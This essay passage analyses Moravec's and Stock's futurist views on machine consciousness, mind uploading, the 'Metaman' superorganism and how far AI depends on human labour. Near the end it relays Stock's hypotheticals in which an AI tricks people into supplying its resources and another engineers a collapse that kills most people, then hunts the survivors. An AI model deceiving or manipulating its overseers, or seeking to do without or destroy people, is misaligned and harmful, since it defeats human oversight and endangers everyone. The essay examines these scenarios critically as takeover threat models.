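Moravec's better reply is that the human can be sure the statement is true only by being sure that the algorithm never goes wrong. Moravec's robot points out that its society's program has grown through decades of machine learning and is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Human mathematicians make mistakes too, so our minds could be algorithms that are usually right. Moravec argued that inconsistency can even help a reasoner. His example was a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in geometry. It first tested each proposition by measuring a diagram and gave up on any that failed.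 Its diagrams sometimes contradicted one another because of rounding errors, but the program proved theorems much better with diagrams than without.

This leaves Penrose's conclusion unproved but not refuted. He also made a bolder, practical prediction that computers would never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence. A contributor to an online discussion, quoted in Alan Lovejoy's *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* (1990), welcomed this as a testable hypothesis: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong." Lovejoy replied that behavior is testable but consciousness may not be.

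Computers have since proved theorems that make it hard to argue that they lack mathematical insight. Penrose's defenders can reply that the machines still don't understand what they prove. But that position is close to Searle's, which allows for a takeover, so they lose Penrose's assurance that people will stay in charge.

### Would anything human survive?

Penrose found mind transfer horrific, and he did not trust the button that lets the patient compare each layer of the brain with its simulation. He argued in The New York Review of Books that noticing no difference might prove nothing, because many parts of the brain work so subtly that a patient could easily miss the loss of a small piece. As the surgeon removed more, less of the conscious self would remain to notice, and awareness could fade away while the patient kept approving each step.

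Moravec had been thinking about this sort of case since high school. Platt recounts that Moravec once asked a classmate who doubted machines to imagine replacing human neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, and to say when the humanness would disappear. The question is hard, but a gradual change can still be complete, as a sunset is.

The philosopher David Chalmers later offered Moravec's side a stronger argument. He argued that if awareness faded while the brain's working organization stayed the same, a rational, attentive person would be badly wrong about their own experience and have no way of finding out, which he thought implausible. Penrose's scenario requires this kind of mistake, so the dispute depends on how far we trust people to know their own minds while their brains are being replaced. The button can't settle the dispute, because an accurate simulation would make the patient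 report that all was well whether or not awareness had faded.

Leithauser argued that even if the transfer worked perfectly, a deathless human might not be human at all, because mortality shapes human life so thoroughly. He wrote that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct." He thought we can understand *Gilgamesh* or Hamlet's speech about death across thousands of miles or years because we are as helpless before death as the people who made them. An immortal could still read the words, but Leithauser suspected that much of what we revere would lose some of its meaning.

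Moravec would have accepted much of this, since he expected death and identity to lose their present meaning, but he disagreed that it was a loss. "I don't consider it a demise," he told Platt, adding that robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children does. This comparison assumes the likeness that Leithauser doubted, because children are human and can learn to read *Hamlet* as their parents did. But Leithauser may have taken the promise of immortality too literally. In the space-based future that Moravec described in the 1990s, minds that fall behind become raw material for their neighbors, so minds there would have good reason to understand the fear of death.

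Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, gave the most hostile verdict. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons, and the comparison is unfair if it suggests hatred, because Moravec wished nobody harm. Another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism", which is a fairer criticism. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge praised Moravec as more extreme than any other technological optimist.

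Moravec's answers to Platt lend some support to the charge of irresponsibility. When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He said that progress is inflicted on people as evolution is, but then said he was only proposing to give people a choice, since anyone could decline to buy a housecleaning robot. Each household can make that choice, but it gives humanity almost no control over the outcome, because declining to buy a robot does nothing to stop other people's robots from taking over the economy.

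### Is Metaman more than a metaphor?

Stock's book drew milder criticism, and from a wide range of publications. Eliot Cohen covered it in *Foreign Affairs* in March 1994. Reviewers repeatedly questioned whether the planetary organism existed. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found some of the forecasts intelligent but considered Metaman itself a metaphor. David Edge's 1994 review in *Nature* expresses the same idea in its title, *Global supermetaphors*.

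Stock had tried to rule out the reading that Metaman is only like an organism by calling humanity and its creations "truly a living entity", in a passage on organism.earth. Whether Metaman is literally alive matters to his optimism, even though the answer depends mainly on how an organism is defined and the trade routes and telephone cables are the same either way. Living bodies heal wounds and keep themselves in working order, so if Metaman is one of them, we have some reason to expect it to cope with its crises. If it is only like a body in certain respects, someone has to show that self-preservation is among them.

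Patric Hedlund doubted this in her review and pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia, which were already under way when *Metaman* appeared. Television carried the siege of Sarajevo around the world for nearly four years. Metaman's senses and nerves were working, but awareness alone didn't stop the killing, and Hedlund argued that it might not stop Metaman from destroying itself either. Stock could answer that a body survives local injuries and that his forecast of peace concerned the major powers. Yugoslavia is still an awkward case for him, because its republics had shared one economy and one government for decades. They had more of the interdependence he relied on than most countries have with each other, and it didn't prevent war.

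Kenneth Haygood made a broader version of the complaint. He thought Stock's data supported particular points but distracted readers from a deeper examination of the concept, and that Stock hadn't looked at the forces working against it. The Kirkus reviewer had admired the abundance of data in Stock's book. Both reactions are reasonable, because the many examples of cooperation show that it is common but not that it will prevail. To show that, Stock also needed to count the examples of breakdown.

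Kirkus was more interested in the purpose Stock had in mind for Metaman. The reviewer expected some readers to find Stock's human-centered answer to Gaia dangerous and others to welcome it as a corrective to Green ideology. The review cited as an example Stock's remark that humanity has many more important concerns than the loss of the snail darter, a small fish whose protection had held up a dam in Tennessee in the 1970s.

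Stock put people ahead of the fish because human purposes come first, which is hard to reconcile with his position on privacy, where he put Metaman's need for data ahead of people. Since 1993, particular companies and governments have done most of the collecting for their own purposes, and describing their demands as the needs of a shared body makes those demands harder to refuse. The Kirkus reviewer left open whether Stock was a "starry-eyed dreamer or hard-headed prophet".

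Reviewers asked whether Moravec's machines could have minds and whether Stock's organism existed. A negative answer would do more damage to Moravec's argument. If machines can't be conscious, the civilization he wanted to call our offspring would have no conscious members. Stock would lose less if Metaman is only a metaphor, because billions of conscious people would still live in the network he described. He would mainly lose his grounds for expecting it to look after them.

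## Where do Stock and Moravec disagree?

Moravec reviewed *Metaman* in October 1993, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a version in May 1994 as *Birth of a superorganism*. He accepted nearly the whole book, calling Stock's examples "all perfectly sound" and writing that he had come to most of the same conclusions himself. He thought a third of the world's species might die out, most of them beetles adapted to tiny tropical habitats, along with an even larger share of human languages. But he expected new machines, engineered organisms and richer ways of expressing thought to bring more variety than the world had lost. A note about Moravec at the end of the review describes his books as explorations of "the future non-biological components of the Metaman mind".

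Moravec was happy to treat his robots as parts of Stock's superorganism, but he doubted that people would remain useful parts of it. He also thought Stock had overlooked the danger of having only one superorganism.

### The danger of a single organism

Stock stressed that Metaman was robust enough to survive plagues, wars, droughts and famines that covered a whole continent. Moravec answered that if everything depends on a single organism, one failure could destroy everything. Nuclear war seemed to him a fading threat, but he worried about failures that start inside a system that nobody fully understands. He saw hints of such failures in global depressions, speculative bubbles and nationwide utility breakdowns.

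The two men had different dangers in mind. A more connected world is better at sending food to a region where the harvest fails, but its connections also spread failures. In April 2025 the electricity supply of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Engineers restored it by the next day, partly with power from the working grids of France and Morocco, but Metaman has no neighbor that could help restart it.

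Stock's recent statements support Moravec here. In a 2025 podcast interview, Hunger for Wholeness' *How AI Will Shape Personhood with Gregory Stock (Part 2)*, he said that if a solar storm knocked out technology even for a short time, 95% of the population would die. That figure is probably much too high for a short outage, but if Stock believes it, he can hardly call the system robust.

Moravec said he would have more confidence in Metaman once there were several of them, across the solar system or around nearby stars. According to Giulio Prisco's Mindplex review, *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), Stock once thought that our union with technology would carry humanity across the galaxy. He now expects Metaman to stay mostly in the solar system, with a few outposts around other stars, and to focus on computing at ever smaller scales. He reasons partly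 that if advanced civilizations usually spread through space, we should have noticed them by now. Several Metamans within the solar system would still give Moravec much of the insurance he wanted.

Moravec thought Metaman would probably spread into space in artificial forms "that leave biological humans behind", so its copies could outlive the Earth without preserving us. Separate Metamans might also compete with one another. That would bring back the natural selection that Stock thought life had moved beyond, and any Metaman that kept slow or resource-intensive parts out of loyalty would be at a disadvantage.

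### Must an organism keep its cells?

Moravec's main complaint was that Stock "greatly overstates the long-term importance of the human form". He thought people would not remain "competitive components" of Metaman for long, and that automation was already displacing them from productive work. In his view, they could hope for a comfortable retirement or help in rebuilding themselves into something more useful.

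This complaint rests on an argument that Moravec did not spell out. An organism dies if nothing performs its vital functions, but the same kind of cell doesn't have to keep performing them. In the 2025 interview, Stock compared people who want to control technology to two red blood cells discussing how to control the body, and added that a red blood cell could hardly be better off anywhere else. Yet icefish, a family of Antarctic fish, have lost the working red blood cells their ancestors had. Very cold water holds so much oxygen that their blood can deliver enough of it dissolved in the plasma.

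Mitochondria would be a better example for Stock. They release energy in our cells and descend from bacteria that moved into a larger cell well over a billion years ago. Almost every complex organism still has them, so a partnership between very different living things can last. But mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't live on their own. If people stay in Metaman the way mitochondria have stayed in cells, our descendants may remain part of it permanently without being much like us.

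We can't tell from biology which example applies to humans, but the examples do show a gap in Stock's argument. Even if Metaman is an organism and people perform many of its functions, people may not always be part of it. Stock also needs the premise that at least one of those functions is necessary and can never pass to anything else.

A data center, for example, might employ technicians to replace failed drives, electricians to maintain the power supply and guards to watch the gate, while its suppliers employ miners, chip engineers and truck drivers. Machines could take over these jobs one at a time, first replacing the drives, then maintaining the wiring some years later, and likewise at the mine and the chip factory. Throughout, the center would keep running and depend on its suppliers as much as before. In the end, every exchange that made Stock call the system alive would still take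 place, but only machines would take part.

People are still the data center's customers and give the whole system its purposes, but a system can keep itself going with whatever goals it has, as bacteria did for billions of years before anyone had purposes in the human sense. Conscious experience is a more appealing candidate for what only people can contribute, since Stock thinks nothing will replace the experiential side of life. Experience may well be what makes a civilization worth having, but it isn't what keeps the machines running. According to Mindplex, Stock also expects AI to become conscious within 200 years, in which case people won't be the only ones who have experiences.

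Moravec's conclusion also requires that human work one day be worth less than it costs to support a person. Machines could be better than people at everything and still leave them useful work. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, and the same is true of workers. But that work might not pay enough to live on. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed. The same hadn't begun to happen to human workers when Moravec wrote the review, and the number of jobs in the United States has grown since, from about 110 million in 1993 to almost 160 million in 2025.

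### Stock's later answers

Stock discussed Moravec in *The Last Human*, the opening chapter of his 2002 book on genetic engineering, *Redesigning Humans*. He wrote that the ultimate question of our era was whether the leading edge of life would move from flesh to silicon, as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed.

Stock debated Kurzweil in Palo Alto. Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* quotes Stock as doubting that a move to a "non-organic substrate" would happen any time soon. He said that joining biology to machinery was too complex, and that he wasn't going to have brain surgery to install "the moral equivalent of an electronic toaster".

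In a mailing-list reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described a bolder argument that Stock made in the same debate. According to Yudkowsky, Stock said that machines would pull so far ahead that they would have no use for humans and would leave us to survive on our own resources. Stock also said that uploading and brain implants would be too hard to be practical, so people would keep their biology.

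By 2025 Stock was arguing almost the opposite. *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, released that December, concerns people born after 2022, who will grow up surrounded by AI. Stock considers three paths for the next two centuries. He dismisses the first, in which AI wipes us out, because people are essential to building and maintaining the infrastructure AI runs on. He had said on the podcast that technology is "super dependent on us" and that if people disappeared, the power grids would soon break down, however intelligent the machines were. In another episode, Hunger for Wholeness' *Who Is “Generation AI”?*, he cited the mutual dependence of people and machines to argue against a book by Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and called the book's view of life superficial.

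In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from *Generation AI*, Stock imagines an AI of middling intelligence that wants more electricity, memory and chips. It decides to trick people into supplying these while they believe the machines are serving them. He writes that people are already carrying out this plan, though they would call it ridiculous. They work late to build server farms, dig up rare earths and put AI in charge of weapons. An AI would have no reason to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

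This is a good argument about the present. But in the same extract Stock tells a second story to show how easily an AI could exterminate us if it wanted to. The AI waits a hundred years while people and machines together build robots that run the factories and learn "to do everything humans now do in the world". Then the AI switches itself off. Transport, water and heating stop everywhere, and 95% of people die within months. Later the machines turn themselves back on, hunt down the survivors and have the planet to themselves, with almost all its technology still working.

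Stock doesn't believe this will happen. Yet the story works only if machines can eventually manage without people, so by telling it he gives up the claim that they will always need us. He can still claim that they would have no motive to harm us. He argues that we use little energy by their standards, that they would prefer the cold of space to our wet planet, and that only a heartless and incurious AI would destroy its own parents. These may be good reasons, but they concern what AI will want, and Stock doubts that we can decide that for long. In the episode on "Generation AI", he said that in the far future we won't be able to give AI our values "in any real way".

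Machines' dependence on people ends in the future Stock hopes for as well as in the one he fears. In Hunger for Wholeness' *Can AI Calm Our Fear of Death with Gregory Stock*, he predicted that goods would become largely free once machines can replace human labor in manufacturing and everything else. So the abundance he looks forward to arrives when people stop being necessary. He can still expect people to be permanently safe, but he can't base that safety on our usefulness.

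### How far does AI depend on people in 2026?

Moravec accepted in *Mind Children* that our culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", and he expected this to last until machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Machines have made much more progress on some of these than on others.

AI systems have come furthest with self-improvement, because they consist largely of software and can now write a good deal of software. Stock told Hunger for Wholeness in 2025 that computer programmers were among those losing work to AI, while plumbers would be among the hardest to replace. People still decide what to build and check much of the result, but before many more years pass, they may no longer be needed for much of this work.

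Physical work is changing more slowly. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces in the world, and vehicles on overhead rails have carried silicon wafers between machines for two decades. But TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, still employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom adjust the process or repair equipment when it drifts out of tolerance. Running the power grid takes few people when everything works, but crews have to rebuild the lines when a storm brings them down. The United States alone has more than 100,000 line workers.

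Repair is hard to automate because faults differ. A factory can arrange a job so that the situation is the same every time, but a repairer has to find out what went wrong, often in a place that wasn't designed for robots. Today's humanoid robots are slow even at serving breakfast in a model apartment. If people disappeared tomorrow, Stock would be right about the power grids, and most would probably fail within days.

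None of this shows that machines will always depend on humans. Repairing a power line takes hands, judgment and training, and there is no known reason why a machine could never have all three. Stock's best argument for permanent dependence is that Earth is a "wet, hostile environment for computers". But engineers already run sealed electronics on the sea floor, and if machines would be better off in space, that is a reason to expect them to leave Earth without us.

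The dependence also protects fewer people than Stock suggests. He compared individual creatures to the proteins in a body, each expendable but "necessary as a whole". But AI needs only the people who make chips, supply power, mine materials and keep everything running, along with those who feed and house them. That workforce is very large, but it leaves out billions of people.

Stock expects everyone to become completely dependent on AI, even for finding their way around and remembering things. But each job that a robot learns makes AI a little less dependent on us. The mutual dependence Stock describes may last for decades, and that would be valuable time, but people will have less bargaining power at the end of it than they have now.

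### What is left for people who don't want to change?

By 2025 Stock had come close to Moravec on the human form as well. Mindplex quotes him as saying that within 200 years "people will be able to upload", though in 2002 he had considered uploading impractical. He thinks the sick and dying might upload first. Stock presents uploading as the most speculative of three paths. In Prisco's summary of this path, those who stay biological could eventually fade away. On another path, people remain essentially biological, with edited genes and longer lives, but gradually incorporate more technology.

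Moravec called the replacement of humans by robots a continuation, while Stock called the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by its offspring a pseudoextinction. In 2002 Stock saw these as very different prospects, writing in *The Last Human* that changing our own biology "seems tame compared to giving way to machines". Uploading makes it harder to separate biological change from replacement by machines. An upload has no genes, so if uploads count as our successors, succession doesn't depend on biological descent.

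Stock and Moravec would still disagree if everyone retired in comfort, nobody uploaded, and each generation had fewer children until the last human died of old age among helpful robots. Moravec would say that humanity had continued, because its culture had. By Stock's definition the species would be extinct, because no line of descent leads from any particular person to the robots. His definition requires successors who begin as someone's child or, if he extends it to uploads, as someone's mind.

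Stock defines human continuation more strictly than Moravec does, and his extermination story shows why the difference matters. The machines that hunt down the last survivors have inherited human culture, including its libraries. If inheriting the culture is enough to continue humanity, then these machines continue it. Moravec certainly didn't want that outcome, but he would need something besides cultural inheritance to explain what was wrong with it.

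The choice of word makes little difference to people who would rather stay as they are. Moravec at least had a plan for them, funded by taxes on robot companies. "I really see no alternative but retirement," he said in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair*, adding that the trick was to handle it gracefully.

Stock has no comparable plan. According to Mindplex, he opposes precautionary bans on AI and welcomes competition between the United States and China. On the podcast he advised listeners to adapt and "have a little faith".

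He also explained, perhaps without meaning to, why declining would be hard. In *The Last Human* he discussed the 1998 Tour de France, where police found team staff carrying erythropoietin, a hormone that can raise a cyclist's endurance by 10 to 15 percent. He wrote that once one athlete takes such a drug, others "must follow suit to stay competitive", and he saw similar pressure on students taking tests and people working two jobs. In his account nobody has to force people to change, because those who refuse fall behind those who don't, much as Moravec expected all unmodified humans to fall behind machines.
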